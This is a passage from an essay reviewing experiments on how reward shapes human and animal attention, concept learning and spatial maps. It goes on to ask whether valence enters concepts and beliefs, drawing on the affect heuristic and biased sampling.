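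Watson and colleagues compare this to sign-tracking in animals. If a lever slides into a rat's cage just before food arrives elsewhere, some rats gnaw the lever instead of going to where the food will be. In both cases, a signal of reward attracts behaviour that does nothing to obtain the reward.

### Reward or practice?

Anderson's participants had searched for red and green as well as earning money from them, and people can keep noticing something simply because they have spent a long time looking for it. Anderson and colleagues addressed this by training ten more people the same way for a flat payment of $25, with no reward on individual trials. The trained colours did not slow these people afterwards, but with only ten people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few milliseconds.

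In 2016 Sha and Jiang reported that colours people had searched for without reward also captured attention, and that rewarding the search made no difference. If past searching fully explained the effect, "value-driven capture" would be the wrong name for it. A larger replication of Anderson's short experiment had the opposite result. Forty people trained with rewards took 688 milliseconds to respond when no trained colour was on the screen, 689 with the low-value colour and 698 with the high-value colour. Another 40 people, trained without rewards, took 674 milliseconds when no trained colour was present and 673 when one was.

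The two groups came from different universities, so the comparison between them is not perfectly controlled. The comparison within the rewarded group is better because each person had searched for both colours equally often, so practice cannot explain why the high-value colour slowed them by 9 milliseconds more than the low-value colour. In the original experiment, the low-value colour slowed people half as much as the high-value colour did, and some of that slowing could have come from practice.

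Practice is also an unlikely explanation when people never had to look for the colour, as in Le Pelley's task. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* reports that pairing a colour with reward is enough to make it capture attention, without training people to attend to it. Practice probably produces some capture under some conditions, as Sha and Jiang found, but reward adds to it.

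### Does a useful colour capture attention without money?

A colour that predicts reward is also informative, and people may learn to notice whatever has given them information. Doyle, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-driven attentional capture*, tested this with 120 people, without monetary rewards. During training, people searched for targets in four colours. Before each display, a cue showed either the target's colour or two colours it might be. People therefore learned something new from the target's colour when the display appeared only if the cue had shown two colours.

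In a later test where colour was irrelevant, people's eyes went to colours from the ambiguous trials 25% of the time and to colours from the exact trials 23% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. When none of the four colours was present, their eyes went to any given non-target shape 14% of the time. Response times did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Doyle and colleagues conclude that a history of being informative is enough to make a colour attract the eyes. But the ambiguous trials were also harder. People answered 78% of them correctly, compared with 86% of the trials with exact cues, and took about 40 milliseconds longer. They may have remembered the informative colours better because they had worked harder to find them. Seeing the word "correct" after a trial may also be mildly rewarding, but people saw it less often with the informative colours.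 If attention depended only on the number of successes, those colours would have attracted the eyes less than the others.

If information does capture attention, some apparent effects of reward may have nothing to do with value. This is a reason to give most weight to the difference between high-value and low-value colours. In Anderson's task, both colours marked the target's location, and both predicted the likely payment about equally well. They differed mainly in the size of that payment.

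### How long does an old value last?

Nineteen of the 24 people in Anderson's shorter experiment retook the test between 4 and 21 days later, without retraining. The high-value colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds. Anderson and Yantis later found attention capture after a much longer gap. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, give the gap as nine months, but Garre-Frutos and colleagues say it was more than a year.

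If the effect lasts for months after the payments end, people are still responding to a reward that no longer exists. Milner and colleagues doubted that the effect is that persistent, because most experiments had shown people the previously rewarded colour only 60 to 120 times without reward, which might be too few for them to unlearn the association. They ran five experiments in which people learned that one colour paid and another did not, then returned a week later for a much longer test.

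In the first experiment, people were still searching for the two colours, and they found the previously rewarded one faster. In the next three, the colours were irrelevant and did not reliably capture attention overall. They did so only in the fifth experiment, which had 35 participants and was closest to the usual procedure. In that experiment, people searched for the one shape that differed from the rest, and half of the displays contained neither trained colour. The effect was no longer detectable by the last 100 of the 1,600 trials.

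Milner and colleagues suggest that searching for whatever looks different makes people more easily distracted by other things that stand out, whereas searching for a specific colour protects them. Distractors that appear only sometimes are also harder to ignore. This seems plausible, but the experiments that found no capture of attention had only 17 to 22 people each, so they may have missed a small effect. The evidence that capture had disappeared by the end of the fifth experiment is also weak, because the data from the last 100 trials were less than twice as likely with no effect as with one.

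Earlier work also suggests that people can unlearn attentional capture. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) found that a conspicuous shape was more distracting if its colour had earned people larger rewards, but the extra distraction faded over several hundred unrewarded trials.

Capture can survive months away from the laboratory and still disappear within an hour or two of testing. A simple reward-learning rule allows for this, since a colour's value changes only with new outcomes, not with time. But people see red things every day without earning 5 cents, which should wear the effect away. Since the effect lasts, what they learned is presumably tied partly to the setting, such as the screen and the search task.

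### After the reward loses its value

When payments stop, people also stop seeing the outcome that the colour used to predict. A more revealing test keeps the outcome and changes only its value. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) did this with pictures of fruit. A blue circle, for example, meant people could win a lemon by looking quickly at the diamond, and an orange circle meant a banana. Lemons were worth 500 points and bananas 10, and the points were worth money. If people looked at the coloured circle first, they won nothing.

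After 384 trials, people were looking at the high-value colour more often than at the low-value one. The experimenters then told 51 of them that the two fruits the colours signalled were now worth 10 points each, and told another 55 that both were worth 500. Everyone correctly reported the new values, and nearly everyone knew which colour went with which fruit. But in both experiments, people kept looking more often at the colour that used to signal the more valuable fruit, even when they could see on every trial which fruit they had won.

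These people's knowledge and their stated view of each fruit's worth were up to date, but the old value still influenced where they looked. Earlier experiments had changed the value of food or drink by letting people have as much as they wanted, with mixed results. But in those experiments, looking first at the favoured picture carried no particular penalty, so people may have kept doing it by choice. In Le's task, people lost the fruit if they looked at either coloured circle.

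The result is also hard to explain with the simplest account of capture, in which a colour's pull on attention is just the brain's running estimate of its reward. If each trial moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received, 20 wins would close nearly 90% of the gap between the colours after bananas rise from 10 points to 500. People had 96 trials with the banana colour in this phase and showed little sign of adjusting to the change.

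Yet attention could change quickly when people had something to gain from it. In a third experiment, with 86 people in three groups, Le and colleagues swapped the values for two groups, so that lemons were worth 10 points and bananas 500. People who were told about the swap but could not see which fruit they were winning no longer favoured either colour. Those who were told and could also see the fruit began to favour the newly valuable colour. This reversal narrowly missed statistical significance across all trials but was clear in people's fastest eye movements. Most of the change happened within the first block of 24 trials.

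Le and colleagues suggest that updating attention takes effort, and that people make the effort only when one outcome is worth more than another. When both fruits are worth the same, attention stays as it was. This explanation fits all three experiments, but nobody measured effort. If it is right, an old value can persist most easily after the reason for it is gone when nothing new competes with it.

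### Do people have to know which colour pays?

The evidence is mixed on whether people learn value-driven capture without realising it, though many researchers have described it that way. Some experiments have found capture in people who could not say which colour signalled more reward, while others have found it only in people who could. In an earlier study by Garre-Frutos and colleagues, only people who had been told about the colours learned to favour the high-value one.

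Telling people that a colour matters also makes them attend to it, so either the knowledge or the attention could be responsible. Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. All 153 people did Le Pelley's task without being told what the colours meant. On 12 to 24 of the 288 trials, just after the points appeared, 77 of them had to report the colour of the distracting circle and the other 76 had to report which side it had been on. Because these questions came without warning, people had to keep the colour or the side in mind throughout the task.

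The high-reward colour slowed the people who reported colour by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward colour did. For those who reported location, the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, which was not significant. The two groups were about equally aware of which colour earned more reward, so awareness does not explain why they differed. Separately, people who were more aware showed more capture by the high-reward colour. Knowing about the reward therefore seems to increase capture, but attending to the colour increases it even without that knowledge.

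The difference between the groups barely passed the statistical test the researchers had registered in advance. The location group's data are also compatible with a small amount of capture, up to about 7 milliseconds. The evidence is stronger when combined with the researchers' earlier studies of the same task. On average, the high-reward colour added 12 milliseconds when people had a reason to attend to colour and 2 milliseconds when they did not.

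This could explain several other results. Anderson's volunteers were not told which colour paid more, but they had to attend to colour to find the target. Watson's students learned what the colours meant before they began. By contrast, in *Distraction driven by reward history*, De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti (2026) trained 69 people on a letter-identification task in which they could ignore the colour that predicted reward. In the later test, distractors in rewarded colours did not slow people overall, but only when the previous trial's distractor had been in an unrewarded colour. If the previous distractor had also been in a rewarded colour, people seemed better able to ignore the next one.

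Averaging over all trials would have hidden that pattern, which may explain why some experiments find no effect. But most of De Cesarei's volunteers saw sums of money on the screen that they would never receive, so weak rewards could also be the reason.

Across the wider literature, the effect is modest. A 2020 meta-analysis by Rusz and colleagues, which Garre-Frutos and colleagues use as a benchmark, estimated it at 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.48. The average slowing is therefore about a third as large as its spread from person to person. If the spread follows a bell curve, roughly 64% of people would be slower with a high-value distractor than with a low-value one, and the rest would show no difference or be faster. Some of that spread is measurement noise, since a difference of 10 milliseconds is hard to measure in any one person.

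Such noise may also affect claims about who is most vulnerable. Anderson and colleagues found that people who could hold fewer coloured squares in mind were more distractible, with a correlation of about −0.47 in both main groups. Milner and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 111 people and did not find it.

These experiments measure whether a colour draws attention away from something else, while the experiments with patterns people could not see measured how well they perceived a pattern. Reward could affect the two differently, which may explain why people need to attend to colour here even though reward improved their perception of the unseen patterns.

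### Is dopamine responsible?

Doyle and colleagues cite brain imaging that links value-driven capture to dopamine. Other researchers have found that how much a person's attention depends on value correlates with dopamine in their striatum. These findings fit the idea that reward prediction errors train attention, but a correlation across people cannot show that dopamine caused the capture. People who are more distracted by a colour might release more dopamine because they noticed it.

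A behavioural experiment from Doyle's laboratory tested the prediction-error account more directly. Under temporal difference learning, if a cue shows exactly which colour is coming, and the colour determines the payment, the cue should replace the target's colour as the predictor of reward. High-value and low-value colours should then differ less in how strongly they later capture attention.

The experiment did not find the predicted result. Colours that had followed an exact cue captured less attention, but this was equally true of high-value and low-value colours, and the size of the reward had no overall effect. Another laboratory did get the predicted result using a similar procedure. The prediction-error account is therefore plausible but uncertain. The failed prediction led Doyle and colleagues to study information.

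The brain regions that respond to once-valuable distractors also respond to former targets that were never paired with money. Kim and Anderson compared people trained with and without rewards. Colours that had been targets activated these regions in both groups, though the activity was more concentrated in the right half of the brain after unrewarded training. Researchers have called these regions the "value-driven attention network", but they may respond to anything a person has learned is worth noticing.

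Garre-Frutos and colleagues describe a proposal for how reward might change what the network responds to. When a reward arrives, the brain briefly reactivates its representation of the colour that predicted it, and the reactivation and reward together strengthen that representation. This resembles the three-factor rule, with the reactivated representation as the activity and the reward as the third signal. It would also explain why reporting the colour mattered, since people who had to remember the colour until after the points appeared were keeping it active when the reward arrived.

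### A changed representation or a changed priority?

None of the search experiments measured how visual neurons respond to colour. Suppose a person's red-preferring neurons fire 10 times a second for a red circle, their blue-preferring neurons do the same for a blue circle, and a circuit that controls attention gives both signals a weight of 1. Reward could increase the response to red from 10 to 12, or it could leave the response at 10 and increase its weight from 1 to 1.2. Either way, the weighted signal is now 12 for red and 10 for blue, so red will attract the person's attention more often.

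Past reward could change the representation of red, or it could change the readout so that red gets a higher priority. Both changes slow a search by the same amount, so researchers can't distinguish them by measuring response times or eye movements.

Capture comes and goes easily, which suggests that much of it comes from changes in priority. In Milner's experiments it depended on what people were searching for, and in De Cesarei's on what they had seen a few seconds before. In Le's it reversed within about 24 trials when the values were swapped. Lasting changes in the tuning of colour neurons would probably be slower to reverse and less dependent on the task. But reward might change both priority and tuning. If people's visual cortex changed as the touch cortex did in the whisker experiment, a once-valuable colour would be harder to ignore.

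To test whether reward changes how people represent colour, researchers could show them a single patch of colour, with nothing competing for their attention, and measure whether they distinguish shades of the previously rewarded colour more finely than before. Researchers could also measure how the visual cortex responds to that colour while a demanding task at the centre of the screen occupies people's attention. Until someone does this kind of experiment, attentional capture is good evidence that reward changes people's priorities but only weak evidence that it changes how they represent colour.

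A changed priority still matters for knowledge, because it affects what people learn next. In Doyle's experiment, the most attractive colours drew the eyes on 25% of trials, compared with 14% for an ordinary shape. Those colours had previously been informative rather than rewarded, but reward also draws the eyes in Le Pelley's task. Someone who looks more often at red things will gather more evidence about them, even if their brain learns from that evidence without bias.

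This is the sampling route, which does not count against the separation hypothesis. Attention can also shift while the eyes stay still. Because attention helps determine which connections change, two people may then learn different things from the same image, which would count against the hypothesis.

The two effects may also reinforce each other. Garre-Frutos's results suggest that people have to attend to a colour to learn that it predicts a reward, and once they have learned this, the colour attracts their attention. Someone who has learned to notice red is therefore well placed to learn what else red predicts, but may take longer to find out if blue starts to predict the reward instead.

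## Does reward shape concepts as well as sensations?

Past reward can make people notice something as simple as a single colour, but most knowledge depends on combinations of features. Someone picking mushrooms may need to check gill colour and stem shape but can ignore height. To form a concept, a learner has to keep some features and disregard others, so that they can group new examples with old ones. Reward could influence which features the learner keeps. It could also distort a map that the learner already has, or how good or bad a thing is could become part of the concept itself. These three claims need separate evidence, and the evidence is weakest for the idea that ordinary concepts contain value.

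### Learning what a creature likes to eat

In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked people to learn the food preferences of Pac-Man-like cartoon creatures. Each creature was red or green, faced left or right, and had horizontal or vertical stripes. On each trial, a person in a brain scanner saw one creature, guessed which of two fruits it preferred, and immediately found out whether the guess was right.

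Two of the three features determined which fruit a creature preferred. In one block, for example, red creatures with vertical stripes might prefer one fruit and all the others the second fruit, whichever way they faced. People knew that one feature was irrelevant but had to find out which. A block ended after 8 to 12 correct choices in a row, or after 80 trials, and then the rule changed. People who learned the rules faster earned more money. The researchers analyzed data from 33 of the 46 participants. They excluded eleven who did not learn or complete enough blocks and two who moved too much in the scanner.

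People could solve a block by memorising the right fruit for each of the eight possible creatures, or by working out which feature to ignore and learning only four combinations. If the creatures appear in random order, it takes about 22 trials on average to see all eight, but only about 8 to see all four combinations of two features.

Cortese and colleagues modelled both strategies as reinforcement learners. Each learner estimates the reward for every pairing of a creature's features with a fruit, and corrects the estimate using the reward prediction error. The strategies differ only in which features they use. A learner that uses all three has to learn about a red creature with vertical stripes separately for each direction it faces, while one that ignores direction can reuse what it has already learned.

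The feature to leave out is unknown at the start of a block, so the researchers also built a model that runs four learners in parallel, one that tracks all three features and one for each possible pair. The learners whose predictions have been most accurate have the most influence on the next choice. Suppose the colour-and-stripes learner predicts a reward of 0.9 from a choice, while the colour-and-direction learner predicts 0.5. If the choice earns a reward of 1, their errors are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first learner gains influence. In this model, reward prediction errors both select a representation and train the values attached to it.

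It is uncertain whether people do anything like this. Cortese and colleagues acknowledge that their four-part model did not explain people's choices convincingly compared with the simpler strategies. They therefore classified each block by the single strategy that fitted it better, which was the two-feature strategy in 212 of 449 blocks (47%). Most people relied on all three features in their first block and on two in their last. Those who used the two-feature strategy more often also learned faster, but this is almost true by definition, because nobody could solve a block quickly without it.

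### The link between value and vision

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is active when people judge how much something is worth. In the scans, its activity was higher when people saw a creature for which the model predicted a high reward. On those trials, its activity was also more closely linked with activity in the visual cortex, and no other region showed this pattern. People with a stronger link learned the rules faster, but the strength of the link did not significantly predict how often they used the two-feature strategy.

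The ventromedial region was more active in blocks that fitted the two-feature strategy, while the hippocampus was about equally active in both kinds of block. A computer could also identify a creature's features more accurately from activity in either region during two-feature blocks. Cortese and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial region uses value to pick out useful features and influences the visual cortex accordingly, much as orbitofrontal feedback seems to influence the touch cortex in mice.

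But no colour or fruit in this task was better than another. A high expected value meant only that the person was likely to answer correctly, and a green box around the fruit then confirmed the answer. A learner that only tried to predict the colour of the box, with no preference for green, would need to discover the same two features. We therefore can't tell from the scans whether people formed the concept because it brought rewards or because it helped them predict accurately.

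### Paying people for a pattern of brain activity

To test whether reward itself has an effect, Cortese and colleagues brought back 22 of the volunteers for a procedure called decoded neurofeedback, in which a computer reads a person's brain activity as it happens and rewards a chosen pattern. The volunteers could earn up to 3,000 yen a session by making a disc on a screen grow. They did not know that it grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled its response to one feature of the creatures.

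After two sessions of this, they solved 16 more blocks of the creature task outside the scanner. The rewarded feature was relevant to the rule in eight blocks and irrelevant in eight. The two-feature strategy fitted 123 of the 176 relevant blocks (70%) and 90 of the 176 irrelevant ones (51%). The test statistic for this difference is close to the highest possible with 22 people, so the strategy must have fitted more relevant blocks than irrelevant ones for nearly all of them. Compared with the later blocks of the original experiment, their use of the two-feature strategy rose when the rewarded feature was relevant and did not change significantly when it was irrelevant.

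Practice at the creature task can't explain the difference, because the same people did both kinds of block. The difference is fairly good causal evidence that rewarding the neural representation of a feature makes people more likely to build a rule around it, though it comes from one small experiment. People activated the pattern repeatedly while earning the money, and no group activated it just as often for no reward, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from repetition.

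The rewarded feature may also have become more noticeable, as previously rewarded colours do in search experiments. Someone who notices stripes first will quickly find a rule that involves stripes, and the model will usually classify that fast learning as abstraction. Cortese and colleagues argue against attention as the explanation because people did not know which feature they were activating. That makes deliberate attention unlikely, but the feature could still have drawn their attention involuntarily.

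The researchers also leave open whether value helps people construct a new abstraction or only choose among abstractions they already have. Choosing might be enough in this task, since there were only three possible pairs of features and people knew that one of them was correct. It would be a bigger step to show that reward helps people invent a category without being told how many features matter.

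### Rats' maps move towards food

Some neuroscientists suspect that the brain organises ideas with the same system it uses for places. Quanta Magazine's *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* (2019) gives sounds and social hierarchies as examples of what this system might organise. If ideas and places do share a system, the way reward changes spatial maps may suggest how it changes more abstract knowledge.

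The spatial system has two well-known types of neuron. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's firing field. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, has many firing fields, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Two studies published together in March 2019 challenged the widely held view that grid cells give the brain a fixed coordinate system, like latitude and longitude, that does not depend on what is at each location.

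Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, trained four rats on a round board 120 centimetres across with 177 small wells. Each day, they hid food in three new wells and gave the rats about 40 trials to learn where it was. The rats also explored the board without food before and after the training, and the researchers compared how the same cells fired in these two sessions.

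Boccara and colleagues found that many firing fields had moved towards the wells that had held food, including at least one field in 89% of the grid cells. According to Quanta Magazine, the fields that started closest to the food moved the most. The rats also spent more time near the food wells after training, which could have made the fields only appear to move towards them. To check, the researchers compared equal amounts of time at each location and simulated how the cells would have fired if only the rats' movements had changed. The shift remained.

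The grid kept its overall structure. The average field size, the distance between fields and the number of fields per cell did not change significantly. With only 56 grid cells, the researchers could have missed a small change, but the grid had evidently not collapsed around the food.

The change also lasted into the next day, so it was more than a response to food the rats had just eaten. Before the rats had learned the new locations, grid cells still fired more around the previous day's wells than around the wells that were about to hold food. Place cells showed no significant bias of this kind.

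Place cells became more active near the food during the first 15 trials of training, and grid cells only during the next 15. In *Grid cells create treasure map in rat brain*, a press release from ISTA, where the experiment took place, Boccara suggests that grid cells might signal to place cells which regions are relevant. The order of these changes does not fit this suggestion well, at least for new learning, but grid cells could still help the hippocampus recover a map it has lost.

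### A distorted map can be more accurate

The other 2019 study, *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* (Butler and colleagues, 2019), came from Lisa Giocomo's laboratory at Stanford. It compared recordings made while rats foraged for randomly scattered food with recordings made during a memory task, in which rats heard a sound and went to a particular place to get food. Lindsay (2019), in *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position*, reports that the grid had a different orientation in the two tasks. In the memory task, grid cells also fired most near the reward, and this increase faded with distance.

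According to Lindsay, the two tasks took place in different environments, which might have contributed to the rotation, though grids usually keep the same orientation across environments. This difference is less likely to explain the increase in firing around the reward.

Butler and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that estimated a rat's position from the activity of its neurons. The estimates were more accurate in the environment with the fixed reward, particularly near the reward. The distortion had therefore made the neural activity more informative about where the rat was.

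Suppose a cell used to fire when a rat was 40 centimetres along a track, but now fires at 46 because there was food at 50. If other brain regions still treat this cell's activity as a sign that the rat is at 40, the rat will misjudge its position by 6 centimetres. If they have adjusted, there is no error, and the rat has an extra cell to help it distinguish positions near the food. The algorithm could adjust because the researchers fitted a separate version to each environment. Its results show that accurate information was available, but not that the rats' own sense of position improved.

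More recent work has not always found that the grid moves towards a goal. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) looked for both 2019 effects in 81 grid cells, 16 cells that fire along borders and 99 other spatial cells. None of these groups had more firing fields near the goal or fired more strongly there, even after the researchers corrected for the time the animals spent in each place. The paper points out that Boccara's goals kept changing and that Butler's fixed goal was also where the rats received their reward. These task features may determine whether the grid changes, which would make the effect less general than the 2019 studies seemed to imply.

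Two other experiments from 2025 suggest that the grid can switch to a new reference point and still measure distance. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, the grid's reference point changed from the room to a lever that mattered for the task, and the pattern shifted across the floor without rotating. *Grid cells encode reward distance during path integration in cue-rich environments* describes mice on a treadmill with plenty of landmarks. Their grid cells stopped following the landmarks and tracked distance from the last reward, and the pattern restarted at each reward.

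### Is it reward that changes the map?

Like juice after a tone, food in a new place is a fact about the world as well as a reward, so even a map that gives rewards no special weight should change. The best experiments therefore keep everything else as constant as possible. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), researchers moved a reward along a virtual track without changing anything the mice could see. Across 11 mice, only about 21% of the place cells kept firing at the same position on the track. About 5% followed the reward to its new location, and another 16% changed where they fired even though their fields were far from the reward. Others stopped or started firing.

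This seems a large change for moving one reward, but the mice probably also changed where they slowed down and what they did next. Some theorists think place cells represent where an animal is likely to go from its current position. A rat usually heads for food, so a map that only predicted its next locations would give extra weight to places near the food, even with no estimate of value. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) argues that even a recent report of place fields moving towards predicted rewards is compatible with a predictive map. If so, reward may have influenced some of these maps only through the sampling route, by changing the animals' behaviour.

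An experiment on dopamine makes that explanation less likely to be complete. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) recorded from place cells in mice that had learned to expect a reward and then stopped expecting it. The mice remained engaged with the environment, but their place cells were no longer concentrated around the reward location. Place fields elsewhere also moved, and the cells fired less reliably from trial to trial.

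While the mice still expected a reward, dopamine fibres from the VTA to the hippocampus became more active as the mice approached it. Inhibiting the VTA's dopamine neurons had largely the same effect on the map as ending the expectation of reward. So the map depends on a dopamine signal related to reward, although the inhibition may also have reduced the mice's motivation and changed their behaviour.

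The evidence that reward reorganises spatial maps is strong for the hippocampus, where experiments have both moved the reward and intervened directly on dopamine neurons, but less consistent for grid cells. Loren Frank, a neuroscientist who took part in neither of the 2019 studies, told Quanta Magazine that it was a mistake to think the brain had a "pure" representation of space, free of relevance or reward. That seems right for the system as a whole, but about a fifth of the place cells in the 2025 experiment kept firing in the same places. An animal could use cells like these to keep track of its surroundings while the others follow what matters to it.

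### Valence as a dimension of similarity

A rat's map can show the area around food in more detail without representing food as good. Similarly, someone can learn through reward that a creature's stripes are useful without coming to like stripes. In *Valence & Beliefs*, part of a series of essays on valence, Byrnes argues, however, that goodness and badness are part of the content of many concepts.

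The world model learns to predict its inputs, including information from inside the body such as hunger and pain, and he argues that valence is another of these inputs. When the brain groups similar things into a concept, it can therefore judge similarity by valence as well as by appearance and smell.

Imagine someone who likes squirrels and dislikes rats and cockroaches. On a made-up scale of appearance and behaviour, the rat is 2 units from the squirrel and 5 from the cockroach. The squirrel has a valence of +3, and the other two have a valence of −3. The distance between any two animals is

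$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference in features})^2 + w\,(\text{difference in valence})^2}$$

where *w* is the weight given to valence. If *w* is 0, the rat is closer to the squirrel, and the two belong together as rodents. If *w* is 1, the distance from rat to squirrel grows to √(4 + 36), or about 6.3, while the distance from rat to cockroach is still 5. The rat now belongs with the cockroach, as a pest.

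A person can have both concepts because different groupings can give valence different weights. In Byrnes's account, "bird" covers both birds a person loves and birds they can't stand, so valence has little to do with whether something is a bird. But "pest" covers only things with negative valence, and "flourishing" covers only things with positive valence.

Byrnes thinks the same process affects words that seem more neutral. In his invented example, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is inclined to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone who dislikes all religion would group things differently, so the two could use the same word for different concepts. Byrnes sees nothing wrong with a concept that contains valence, but confusion arises when people use a word such as "cult" partly to express dislike while insisting that it only describes the world.

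If valence is one of its inputs, even a learner that only predicts will form different concepts when its rewards are different. Reward could then shape concepts without changing how the cortex learns, and the separation hypothesis would be false for those concepts. Byrnes treats wanting a belief to be true and looking for evidence in its favour as a separate effect of valence.

The claim is easy to accept for "pest", since being unwanted is part of the word's meaning. For words like "religion", it needs evidence that people's feelings affect what they put in the category, which a made-up example can't provide.

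### Do feelings decide what people believe about risk?

Byrnes connects his claim to two well-known psychological effects. The halo effect is people's tendency to rate something's particular qualities more favourably when they like it overall. The affect heuristic is a proposed mental shortcut in which people answer a difficult question about something by consulting their overall feeling about it.

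People who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it less beneficial. Actual risks and benefits probably rise together, because societies tend to ban activities that are dangerous and bring little benefit. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people who dislike a technology rate its risks as high and its benefits as low because both ratings come from the same feeling.

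They first asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and bicycles. About half had to answer each question within about five seconds, which should have made them rely more on feelings. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, which averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −0.71 with the limit and +0.07 without.

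The time limit shortened the average time per rating only slightly, from about 5.5 seconds to 4.4. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation across items for each person, the difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant. This part of the study fits the affect heuristic but is not strong evidence for it.

The second experiment changed what people knew. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, and then read a short text about each one. Each student's texts covered only high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and close regulation but did not mention its benefits. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating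 of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect:

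| What the text described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The texts about low benefits made people rate the benefits lower, but people did not rate the risks higher. If both ratings simply followed an overall feeling, the risk ratings should have risen. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning that something is not very useful may not make people feel much. People may also know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, in which case they were using some knowledge as well as their feelings.

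With such a large sample, we can be fairly confident that information about risk changes people's ratings of benefit. But neither research team measured whether people's feelings about the technologies caused the change. People may have inferred one rating from the other, or based both on a single judgement of overall worth.

Byrnes himself raises the objection that people may hear a factual question as a request for approval. When asked how beneficial nuclear power is, they may answer as if asked whether they favour it. Efendic and colleagues make a similar point, that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". If so, reading about safety could make someone favour nuclear power more without changing their beliefs about how much electricity it produces or what it costs.

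More specific questions would help to settle this. Researchers could have people read only about the safety of nuclear power, then pay them for accurate estimates of the share of a country's electricity it supplies. If their estimates still rose, it would be harder to argue that they were merely expressing approval.

Even that result would not establish Byrnes's claim about concepts. Finucane and colleagues describe feelings as tags on people's mental images of things. A brain could store a neutral concept of nuclear power with a tag attached, and use the tag whenever a question was difficult. Valence would then affect the answers at readout without changing the concept.

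Byrnes's claim is about which things belong together, so the most direct test would be a sorting task. Researchers could show two groups of people the same unfamiliar objects but pair different objects with rewards for each group, so that the groups came to like different ones. Later, with no rewards at stake, everyone would sort the objects by whatever similarities they saw. If people grouped together the objects they had come to like, even when they looked different, valence would be helping to define their categories.

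## In what sense does this make knowledge value-laden?

A sorting task could show that liking something changes how people categorise it, but a changed category is not necessarily a mistaken one. Someone who says that knowledge is value-laden may mean that wishes distort it, or only that people know more about whatever matters to them. One argument seems to support both claims:

1. A learner's world model depends on what evidence it gets, how precisely it registers that evidence, which features it keeps and which signals it treats as part of a thing.
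2. Reward affects at least some of these.
3. So a learner with different rewards would have ended up with a different world model, even in the same surroundings.
4. Knowledge that would have been different under different rewards is value-laden.

The opening premise is hard to deny, and the last is a definition, slightly looser than the one behind the separation hypothesis because it does not hold sensory input fixed. Nearly everything therefore depends on the second premise, which could be true in four ways. Each leads to a different conclusion:

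| How reward has its effect | How two learners' knowledge would differ | Does this make beliefs false? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sampling | They have evidence about different things | It can, if they ignore how they came by the evidence |
| Uneven precision, a result of gating | They know the same things with different accuracy | Not by itself |
| Selective features | They divide the world up differently | Only if a feature they dropped turns out to matter |
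| Value as content | Some of their concepts record how good things are to them | Only if they mistake this for neutral description |

### Looking where one wants to look

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes suggests that the brain has effective protection against wishful thinking, since failed predictions correct the world model whatever the person was hoping for. As a sign of this, Byrnes points out that nobody spends the day opening an empty wallet and expecting each time to find it full of cash.

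The brain can test its predictions only against the input it receives, and people's decisions affect that input. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about what they are doing. Their world model will then learn the belief from the stories by ordinary prediction.

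All of those stories may be true, but it is a mistake to treat them as a fair sample of socialists. Readers could avoid this mistake by remembering how they found the stories.

People can also end up with a skewed sample even when they have no preferred conclusion. Suppose an office coffee machine is equally likely to produce a good cup, worth +1, or a bad one, worth −1, so its true average is 0. Each new employee tries one cup. Those who get a bad cup never go back, while those who get a good one have a second. If each employee rates the machine by the average of their cups, half rate it −1, a quarter rate it 0 and a quarter rate it +1. They all tasted the coffee correctly, but their average rating is −0.25 because only those who got a good first cup tried another and could revise their rating.

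Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. *The road not taken* suggests that it may matter for discrimination against minority groups, because people readily generalize from a bad experience with one person to others with similar features. Someone who then avoids the whole group never finds out that the impression was wrong.

Avoidance preserves a belief without strengthening it. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* illustrates this for anxiety with Susie, who is afraid of coffee shops. Staying away prevents her from learning that they are harmless, but it does not explain how her fear grew. Searching for confirmation, as Byrnes's reader does, can however strengthen a belief.

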